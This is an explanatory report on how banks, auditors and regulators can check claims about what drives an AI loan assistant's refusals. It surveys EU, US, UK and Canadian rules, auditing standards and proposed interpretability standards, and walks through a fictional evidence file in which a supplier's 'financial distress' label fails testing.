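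- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to override it.
- Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of decisions that seriously affect them. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The accuracy figure in Article 13 describes the system's output, so an assistant could predict repayment well and still come with a false account of how it reaches its predictions. Article 86 comes closer to requiring a true account, because an explanation that names the wrong elements does not explain the decision. But it sets no test for whether an explanation is true, and an applicant who finds one clear and meaningful has judged only whether it is plausible. None of the three articles mentions evidence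 from a model's internals.

These duties were due to start for credit systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for credit and the other uses on the same list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready, according to the regulation's preamble. The amendment itself entered into force on 27 July 2026, which has caused some confusion about dates. Duties that it does not specifically address keep their original dates, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

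Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act, so its original date of 2 August 2026 still stands. But the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk are postponed, and it is unclear whether an applicant can use the right before those rules take effect. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also exempt systems already on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly or they are intended for use by public authorities. A loan assistant that the bank buys now could therefore remain exempt after December 2027.

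The amendment's strictest accuracy requirements are in its enforcement powers. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems directly, can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. Companies that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request face fines. To obtain correct and complete explanations during an inspection, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover. These powers cover only the systems it supervises directly, which may not include a bank's loan assistant.

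Developers of the underlying models have separate duties, which the amendment did not postpone. They can show compliance by following the voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice from July 2025. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can obtain it again). A claim that met all three conditions would be close to "checked", but the code applies them to evaluations of a model's risks. Most of its example methods, such as benchmarks and simulated attacks, examine behaviour, and it does not require developers to explain the mechanism behind a result.

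### The reasons a refused applicant must receive

Older laws already give the bank stricter duties towards applicants. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The bank therefore might not escape this duty by calling the assistant's output a recommendation.

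In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The court suggested that a company might comply by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be accurate, but the bank could follow the court's suggestion by editing an application and rerunning the assistant, without examining its activations.

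The American rule is more explicit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under its official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The lender does not have to prove its reasons before sending them, but it may have to defend them later.

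"Financial distress" would be a poor reason even if the supplier's claim were true, because it is a feature's label and the applicant cannot tell which fact in the application activated the feature. "Two missed payments in the past year" is more specific, and the bank can test it by removing the missed payments and rerunning the application.

### What financial supervisors expect

In banking, model risk means the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. American banks followed 2011 guidance on this risk, known as SR 11-7, for 15 years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, with the agreement of two other federal banking agencies. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

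To validate a model under the guidance, reviewers assess its conceptual soundness (whether its design and assumptions make sense), compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor whether it continues to perform as expected. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as more practical ways to judge soundness. A bank can therefore choose the comparison and not examine the model's internals.

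The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, so it excludes the language models that most current interpretability research examines. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems through their existing risk management. The guidance is also not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

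In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It allows a bank to consider a model's interpretability and explainability when rating its complexity, so a model that is hard to interpret may receive closer scrutiny. The statement does not set a test for the explanation itself.

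Of the three, Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has the most detailed rule on explanation. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. Until then, an earlier version covers only institutions that take deposits, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. The new guideline applies to all kinds of AI models. The explanation a model needs depends on its purpose, autonomy, applicable regulations and possible effects on customers.

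Reviewers who did not develop the model must evaluate whether it is explainable enough for its intended use. If it is a "black box", the institution should consider other controls. The institution may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them, or if those responsible can justify using the model anyway. But a reviewer could find the level of explanation adequate without testing whether the explanation is true.

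The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a non-binding toolkit for securities supervisors in May that covers both generative and agentic AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes the report as listing "explainability challenges" among the risks that may emerge. IOSCO has since turned to how firms govern, disclose and record their use of AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). The toolkit may influence what supervisors ask firms, but it gives firms no new legal duty to explain a model.

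*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a non-binding document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the clearest definition of an accurate explanation as one that correctly reflects why a system produced its output. It distinguishes this property, which it calls explanation accuracy, from whether an explanation is meaningful to its audience and from the accuracy of the system's decisions. The distinction between meaningful and accurate explanations is close to the one between plausible and faithful explanations. Neither the NIST document nor ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 international technical specification that describes objectives and methods for explaining AI systems, sets a pass mark.

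| Text | Status in December 2026 | Explanation required | Accuracy required | Proof from internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Credit systems from 2 December 2027 | Information for interpreting output | Users must be able to interpret it correctly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Original date stands, effect unclear | Yes, to the affected person | Implied | No |
| GDPR | In force | Yes, for automated decisions | Yes | No |
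| Regulation B | In force | Yes, specific reasons | Yes, explicitly | No |
| US model-risk guidance | Current, not enforceable, excludes generative AI | No | No | No, but interpretability measures are an option |
| UK statement SS1/23 | In force | No fixed requirement | No separate test | No |
| Canadian Guideline E-23 | From 1 May 2027 | As much as the use requires | No separate test | No |
| IOSCO toolkit | Published, non-binding | No | No | No |
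| NIST's four principles | Published, voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | No |

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

A general auditing standard covers some of what these rules leave out. International Standard on Auditing 500, whose current British edition is the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), requires auditors to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence for their conclusions. It is written for audits of financial statements, so it would apply directly if, for example, the assistant's output affected the bank's estimate of future loan losses. It is also a useful model for other reviews of the assistant.

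Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. Appropriateness is its quality, which means its relevance and its reliability in supporting the conclusion. Applied to the claim that "financial distress" drives refusals, the terms mean roughly this:

| Term | What the reviewer has to decide | Evidence that falls short | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Whether the test bears on the claim | Texts that activate the feature | Refusals counted before and after changing the feature |
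| Reliable | Whether the source and method deserve trust | A result from the supplier that nobody else can rerun | A rerun by an independent team, with null tests |
| Sufficient | Whether there is enough evidence for the risk | Ten letters that the supplier chose | A random sample of real refusals |

In the standard's example of relevance, an auditor who inspects a bond certificate learns that the bond exists, but not necessarily who owns it or what it is worth. The supplier's page of example texts is similarly limited as evidence.

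The amount of evidence an auditor needs rises with the risk and falls with the quality of the evidence. Suppose an auditor draws 59 refused applications at random, reruns each with the feature turned down, and finds that the assistant now approves all of them. If the feature made no difference to 5 per cent of refusals, a sample of 59 would miss every such case only about 4.8 per cent of the time:

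0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The auditor could therefore be 95 per cent confident that turning the feature down reverses more than 95 per cent of refusals. Comparing the label with even 59,000 letters would not test the causal claim, and the standard says that more evidence may not make up for its poor quality.

It also treats answers from staff as useful evidence, but usually not enough by themselves. The supplier's assurances are evidence of this kind, and by analogy, so are a model's own explanations. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, those explanations seldom mentioned the expert's opinion.

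Evidence from different sources, or of different types, usually gives more assurance than the same items considered separately. A feature intervention and a test on pairs of letters would support each other, but two analyses that both use the supplier's dictionary would do so much less. Auditors must also take account of evidence that contradicts a claim. A refusal to provide something can also be evidence, so the auditor should record it if the supplier declines to disclose its failed runs.

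A specialist the bank hires to explain the assistant resembles what the standard calls a "management's expert". If the expert's work is significant, auditors have to evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it supports the particular claim. Even a well-known laboratory that meets the first requirement may have studied an earlier version of the assistant, in which case its work may not support a claim about the current one.

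The standard may become stricter. Its international board, the IAASB (2026), published proposed revisions for consultation in August. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standards board, summarises the changes. Auditors now have to consider the relevance and reliability of information, but under the proposal they would have to evaluate them. Reliability would have five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would judge which of these matter in each case rather than use them as a checklist.

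Under the proposal, information such as the supplier's page would become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied audit procedures to it. A related change would forbid auditors to design their work in a way that favours supporting evidence or excludes contradictory evidence. The IAASB aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to the March 2026 update of its work plan. They would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, so probably from around the middle of 2029.

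Auditors face the same question about their own AI tools. Participants at roundtables that the IAASB summarised in February wanted tools to be explainable enough for their intended use, with suitable checks on their output. ISCA's *International News* reports that the board published its first guide to managing the quality of such tools on 11 November. An auditor who uses a language model to check the supplier's feature labels also needs evidence that the model can check them correctly.

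### Independent validation and effective challenge

Independent validation is one form of what the Federal Reserve calls effective challenge, in which objective experts analyse a model critically and bring about changes. The experts must be independent and have enough standing in the organisation for others to act on their findings.

Each condition is hard to meet for an interpretability claim. Many of the people with the necessary expertise work for AI developers or sell interpretability tools, and even an independent consultant may have to use the supplier's dictionary. The bank's validators may also lack the standing to get their findings acted on. They could conclude that the feature responds to anxious writing, and the lending department could still record "financial distress" as the reason for refusals.

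A better process would let the validators propose a rival label, choose letters that could distinguish the two labels, and agree in advance which result would count against the supplier. They would also need the authority to remove the supplier's label from the bank's records. Under the guidance, internal audit would then check whether this process was rigorous, without repeating it.

Buying the assistant does not excuse the bank from this work. The Federal Reserve accepts that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to understand the design and performance of the models they buy. That expectation does not formally cover generative models, but the problem is the same. If the supplier withholds everything needed for an intervention, the validators can test the assistant's decisions but should record the claim about the feature as unverified.

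Under the guidance, the quality of validation also depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. That makes sense here, because a separate department that only reads the supplier's report has not independently checked anything. A researcher at the supplier who reran the study with a new dictionary might provide better evidence, even with a weaker claim to independence.

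### Whether compliance becomes paperwork

Critics object that rules of this kind reward documents more than understanding. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997), writing about auditing in general, that when auditors cannot easily examine an activity, they tend to examine the systems meant to control it, and organisations learn to produce systems that are easy to audit. A bank could have an owner, a reviewer, an approval and a next review date for its explanation of the assistant even if nobody had tested it.

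An explanation could satisfy these rules without being checked against the model. Under the Canadian guideline, an institution largely decides how much explanation a use requires, and its own reviewers then judge whether the model provides it. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation to be clear and meaningful, but a good writer could produce one without access to the model. In experiments, people accepted wrong AI answers after reading fluent arguments, which suggests that reviewers might be satisfied too easily.

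Records are still needed to rerun tests and to find out who ignored a failed one. The American agencies made their guidance unenforceable, which reduced the pressure to produce paperwork but also removed a reason for reluctant banks to run the tests. A more direct remedy would be to record what result would have refuted each explanation. Researchers' proposed standards go further in this direction than any current rule.

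Others argue that banks can satisfy the rules with outcome testing alone. The American guidance defines validation largely by how a model performs. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested that it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. Regulation B concerns the factors behind a decision, and a bank can investigate those by changing details in the application. This approach avoids uncertain feature labels and doesn't require access to the supplier's model weights.

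This argument is strong, but simple outcome tests can mislead. Suppose an applicant has missed payments and very high rent, and either is enough for a refusal. A bank that removed one fact at a time would still see a refusal and conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would bring an approval. An application with ten facts has 1,023 possible combinations of changes, and a computer can test them all for one letter. The bank can therefore fix the problem with a more thorough outcome test, without looking inside the model.

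The bank can compare predictions with real outcomes only for the applicants it approves, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Neither more computing nor internal evidence supplies those missing outcomes, though internal evidence could help the bank predict the assistant's decisions on kinds of application that nobody has tried.

For an ordinary refusal, the bank can give reasons based on facts in the application and support them by rerunning the application with those facts changed. None of these rules require it to mention the feature. If it does tell a supervisor that "financial distress" drives refusals, the rerun applications are not evidence for that claim.

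## Proposed standards, applied to one claim

If the bank wants to tell a supervisor that "financial distress" drives refusals, it needs evidence about the feature, but there is no agreement on what that evidence should include. Researchers have proposed several standards, most in 2026. They differ mainly in what someone making a claim would have to show, such as the assumptions behind it, a prediction that could have failed, or agreement between analysts who made different reasonable choices.

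### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a habit from econometrics, where authors explain at the outset why their data can support a causal conclusion. They would require five things of an interpretability paper:

1. Its abstract states whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
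3. A numbered section lists the identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what remains of their conclusions if key assumptions fail.

A claim about a sparse autoencoder feature, like the supplier's, rests on four assumptions in their list: the dictionary has recovered the model's own units, the feature doesn't split into simpler ones, it represents a single concept, and the dictionary has missed nothing that matters causally. Leask and colleagues' experiments with dictionaries of different sizes cast doubt on the first two, so the supplier would have to explain why its claim holds despite those results.

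Lin and Liu surveyed ten papers from the field's main branches to show that papers omit such statements. One person coded the papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Eight wholly or partly substituted a validation score, such as faithfulness, for stated assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, so these counts don't estimate how common the problem is.

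Two people then independently coded 30 papers. The table shows how often they agreed. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| What the coders judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of causal claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the authors state their assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether they offer a test that could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
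| Whether a validation score replaces the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders found no dedicated section in any of the 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have found one in the main text. This zero therefore adds almost nothing to the result from the first ten papers. The count for validation scores ranges from 19 to 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolve disagreements. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on assumptions as a sign that papers state them unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would produce the same disagreement.

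Readers can't judge a causal claim without knowing its assumptions, so the case for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A bigger weakness is that authors could comply by copying standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to look for substance, but an author can still meet their fourth requirement by stating what would refute an assumption, without running the test.

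When authors can't narrow the evidence down to one mechanism, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* proposes that they report every explanation the evidence hasn't ruled out and what would refute each. The paper warns that language models tend to turn many possible explanations into a single fluent story. By this standard, the supplier should have reported "financial distress or missed payments" until a test distinguished between them.

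### Making predictions that could fail

Beyond disclosure, Lee and colleagues ask that a claim meet three criteria. It must be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning it also holds on inputs unlike those used to find it; and predictive, meaning it forecasts what the model will do in new conditions. They consider the first two necessary but not sufficient, because in the translation example "doctor" and "male" can both meet them and differ only in what they predict for new sentences.

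The researchers rate four families of methods against these criteria, and none clearly meets all three. Attention maps meet none. Concept bottleneck models, which developers train to make decisions using concepts labelled by experts, are falsifiable but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and probes pass, and both get a "maybe" on the other two criteria. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. A bank should apply the criteria to the particular claim, because a careful study can use a weak method well.

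The timing of a prediction also matters, because almost any result can seem to support a claim after the fact. *Criteria*, part of an online framework for judging interpretability claims, counts a claim as falsifiable only if the author named in advance a result that would disconfirm it. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* similarly proposes registering a prediction first, then testing it blind on models not used to develop it, intervening at several strengths with controls, and finally trying new kinds of data.

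### Whether two analysts would report the same thing

A bank that files a technical explanation with a regulator implies that another competent analyst would have reached a compatible one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this on GPT-2's indirect-object task. The study varied seven choices in the analysis, including the metric and the type of ablation, using only options from published software. A fixed program turned each resulting circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that dominated it.

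Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1 per cent of them. The next, a small circuit mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5 per cent. Mahale proposes that evidence is fit to file only if:

share of analyses that give the most common statement ≥ 1 − α

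Here α is how much disagreement a regulator would tolerate. Even if α is 20 per cent, the required share is 80 per cent, about twice the share he found.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at their layers, the statements differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs. The circuits were also more stable than random ones of equal size. More than half of the surviving analyses used the same one of the four metrics, because his selection rule had removed most of the analyses that used the others. He also counted every combination equally, though careful analysts might avoid some. The study covers one old model and one task.

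His rule tests only whether analysts agree, so analysts who share a mistake would pass it. It is still a useful minimum. The bank could apply a small version by giving two consultants the same assistant and the same question, and comparing the answers they write separately.

### Keeping claims under review

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and small corrections at any time. They don't think a single review can settle a claim in a field that changes this quickly. Experts would turn the lessons from these posts into guidelines, as biologists did when they agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes.

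The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of these turned out to be false. Without such a warning, the bank might never learn that a method in its file had failed elsewhere. But the platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet gathered the active users it would need.

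They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. In their worked example, auditors examine a fictional study of a model that flags heart attacks. The study's prompts, code and replication are sound, but its central claim fails because it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose a patch raises the probabilities of "urgent" and "non-urgent" from 30 to 45 per cent each by making other words less likely. The probability of "urgent" would rise by half, but the two words would still be equally likely.

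Lan and colleagues illustrate automated auditing with a tool that uses a language model to look for evidence of good practice in a written explanation. In an account of the indirect-object circuit, the tool found evidence of most checks, but no sign that anyone had repeated the analysis from different starting points. The tool could save a reviewer time, but a supplier might pass by describing tests it never ran.

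Barez and colleagues regard such proposals as largely conceptual and offer specific measurements. Researchers would have to report five results, including bad ones, alongside simple baselines: whether importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, how stable it is, whether its parts are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use it. Barez and colleagues concede that their pass marks may lack a theoretical basis and that running every test could take too many resources for large studies. Fazl Barez also co-wrote the proposals by Lan and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, so the three are not independent signs of a consensus.

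### Choosing the concepts

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets out eight requirements that divide the work between domain experts and technical auditors. Domain experts define the safety properties, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. Someone then has to translate the explanation into the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour it covers. Anyone who corrects the model must check that the correction lasts and has no side effects.

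According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight standards: finding circuits automatically in large models, and translating them faithfully into domain concepts with measured coverage. Translation is the more pressing problem for the bank, because the supplier has already found a feature but still has to show how well it matches what lenders mean by "financial distress."

Some researchers object that no formal standard can supply such concepts. Somebody has to decide what financial distress means before anyone can test whether it causes refusals, and causal methods don't help with that decision. If one bank defines distress as having missed a payment and another as being unable to pay next month's bills, they are testing different claims under the same name. Similarly, in medicine, whether losing weight prolongs life depends on how people lose it, because exercise and illness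 have different effects.

Joshi and colleagues accept part of this argument, because what anyone can learn about a model depends on the comparisons available to them. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet. A standard can't remove the judgement, but it can require authors to publish their definition, their labelled examples and how often two people agreed when applying the definition, so that anyone who disagrees can point to a particular letter.

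### An evidence file for the loan assistant

The bank and the results in this file are fictional. Before any tests, the bank's validators and the supplier write down the claim, the definitions and the pass marks. A person is in financial distress if they are unlikely to be able to pay next month's bills. The feature "drives refusals" if turning it down lowers the refusal rate by at least five percentage points. An outside consultant runs the tests on release 4.2 of the assistant, using 2,000 recent letters that the supplier has never seen. The assistant refused 600 of them.

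| Link in the claim | Test | Result | What it rules out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dictionary describes the assistant | Use rebuilt activations; at least 98% of recommendations must stay the same | Pass: 98.6% | A dictionary that loses most of what the assistant uses | What it loses on the 28 letters that changed |
| 2. The feature is no accident of one dictionary | Train five dictionaries with new seeds; at least four must contain a close match | Pass: four | A feature that depends on one seed | Whether a different kind of method would find it |
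| 3. The label fits | Use letters that separate distress from missed payments and from an anxious tone | Fail | "Financial distress" and "anxious writing" as labels | Borderline cases and unusual wording |
| 4. The feature causes refusals | Turn it down on all 2,000 letters, and do the same with 100 other features | Pass: refusals fall from 30% to 21%; no other feature lowers them by more than 0.9 points | A feature that only accompanies refusals | Why the assistant still refuses 420 applicants |
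| 5. The result holds in use | Confirm the version and repeat the fourth test on 500 letters from the next month | Pass: refusals fall from 31% to 23% | A result peculiar to the first letters | Other languages, other loans and later releases |

The 98.6 per cent agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because an assistant that approved everybody would agree with the real one on 70 per cent of the letters. The file therefore also records that 22 of the 28 changed recommendations went from refusal to approval. Those 22 are 3.7 per cent of all refusals, and the dictionary may have missed something that matters for refusals.

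The 100 other features serve as a null test for the fourth link. None had as large an effect, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. The consultant also turned the feature up on 200 approved letters that mentioned no missed payment, and the assistant refused 46 of them. The feature can therefore influence decisions in both directions, although the assistant may also reach the same refusals in other ways.

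### The label that failed

The supplier's examples contained both financial distress and missed payments, so the consultant couldn't use them to tell the two apart. The consultant wrote new letters that each contained only one. One applicant had forgotten a card payment while on holiday but had ample savings. Another had never paid late but had lost her job and would run out of money within weeks. In each group, half the letters were calm in tone and half were anxious.

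Two loan officers separately judged whether each applicant was in distress. They agreed on 400 of 430 drafts, and the consultant used those 400, with 100 in each group. The table shows how many letters in each group activated the feature.

| | Mentions a missed payment | Mentions none |
|---|---|---|
| In financial distress | 91 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Not in financial distress | 88 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

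Mentioning a missed payment raised the share of letters that activated the feature by an average of 79.5 percentage points. Distress raised it by 5.5 points, and tone made almost no difference. The validators had agreed beforehand that the label would fail if missed payments had a larger effect than distress, so it failed.

"Missed payments" was named as a rival label before the test, but the bank still shouldn't adopt it based on the same letters that refuted the first label. The consultant used it to predict whether the feature would be active on each of 200 new letters, and 178 predictions were correct. Nobody has yet tested a letter containing the words "I have never missed a payment". If the feature is active there too, the assistant might be counting a good record against an applicant, so the file lists this as the most urgent open question.

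### The approved wording

The supplier had claimed that a feature inside the assistant represents financial distress and drives refusals. The validators approve this instead:

> In release 4.2, a feature that responds to mentions of missed payments contributes to some refusals of personal loans. Turning the feature down cut the refusal rate from 30 to 21 per cent in a test on 2,000 letters in English.

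"Some" is necessary because turning the feature down reversed only 180 of the 600 refusals, a coverage of 30 per cent. "Drives" met the agreed definition, but a reader who hadn't seen it would probably assume the feature explained most refusals.

*How to Audit a Claim*, from the same online framework as *Criteria*, gives a procedure for checking such wording. An auditor identifies the kind of claim, checks that the evidence supports it, looks for overly strong verbs, considers rival explanations, and limits the claim to the conditions tested. "Predicts" is suitable for an association, "encodes" for a representation, and "mediates" for a causal mechanism.

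One of its rules lowers a claim about a causal mechanism to "encodes" or below if nobody has run the proposed circuit alone. The consultant hasn't done this, so the bank would have to give up "contributes to", even though the fourth test directly measured an effect on refusals. The causal ladder that Joshi and colleagues use suits this case better, because it accepts an intervention as enough evidence for a claim about that intervention's effect.

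Under the narrower wording, the bank's compliance team can't give "financial distress" as a reason for refusal. The technical team now knows that turning the feature down would make the assistant give less weight to missed payments, which the bank may not want. The feature was also active on 88 of the 100 letters from applicants who had missed a payment but were not in distress, so the validators have a new concern that the assistant might Refuse such applicants because of the missed payment. They can test this by sending the assistant pairs of letters from well-off applicants, with a forgotten bill mentioned in only one letter of each pair, and counting the refusals for each version.

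### Questions for each reviewer

A risk reviewer can find many of the faults in an evidence file without knowing about neural networks. Other questions require a reviewer who can inspect the code and, ideally, rerun it.

| Question | Who can judge the answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What result would have counted against the claim? | Risk reviewer | Nobody wrote one down before the test |
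| Is the tested version the one the bank uses? | Risk reviewer | It is "very similar" |
| Who chose the letters, and who ran the tests? | Risk reviewer | The supplier did both |
| Which tests failed? | Risk reviewer | There is no list |
| How many refusals does the feature leave unexplained? | Risk reviewer | The file gives only an average score |
| What value did the feature take when you turned it down, and do other values give the same result? | Technical reviewer | The consultant tried only zero |
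| Are the 100 comparison features active about as often as this one? | Technical reviewer | Most are almost never active |
| How often would unrelated features count as a match between two dictionaries? | Technical reviewer | Nobody measured it |
| Does the edited model enter states that real letters never produce? | Technical reviewer | Nobody compared them |

The risk reviewer should ask for dated documents rather than rely on a spoken explanation, since a fluent answer can be wrong. A bank without a technical reviewer should record the first, second and fourth links as unverified.

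### When to check again

The approval should name the events that would reopen it.

| Event | Links to recheck |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or any further training | All five |
| New instructions or filters around the same model | 4 and 5 |
| A new type of loan, a new language, or many applicants starting to write their letters with AI | 3, 4 and 5 |
| A failed attempt to reproduce one of the tests | The link it concerns, and any that depend on it |
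| A newly discovered flaw in one of the methods | Every link that relies on the method |

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that certifiers need reproducible tests they can repeat across model versions. The bank should therefore keep the code, the 400 constructed letters and the pass marks, and the supplier should not train on those letters. Otherwise, a new version could learn to handle them without changing how it treats real applicants.

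The feature was active on 340 of the 2,000 original letters, or 17 per cent. To catch unannounced changes, the bank could measure this share every month and recheck the third and fifth links if it fell below 14 per cent or rose above 20 per cent. A shift might mean only that more applicants had missed payments, but it could also mean that applicants had begun to describe missed payments differently.

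The file should also state what the bank could still claim if a link later failed. The assistant refused 71 per cent of the letters on which the feature was active and 22 per cent of the others. If researchers found a serious flaw in the method used to turn the feature down, the bank would have to withdraw the words "contributes to", but it could still report the difference in refusal rates and use the feature as a warning sign.
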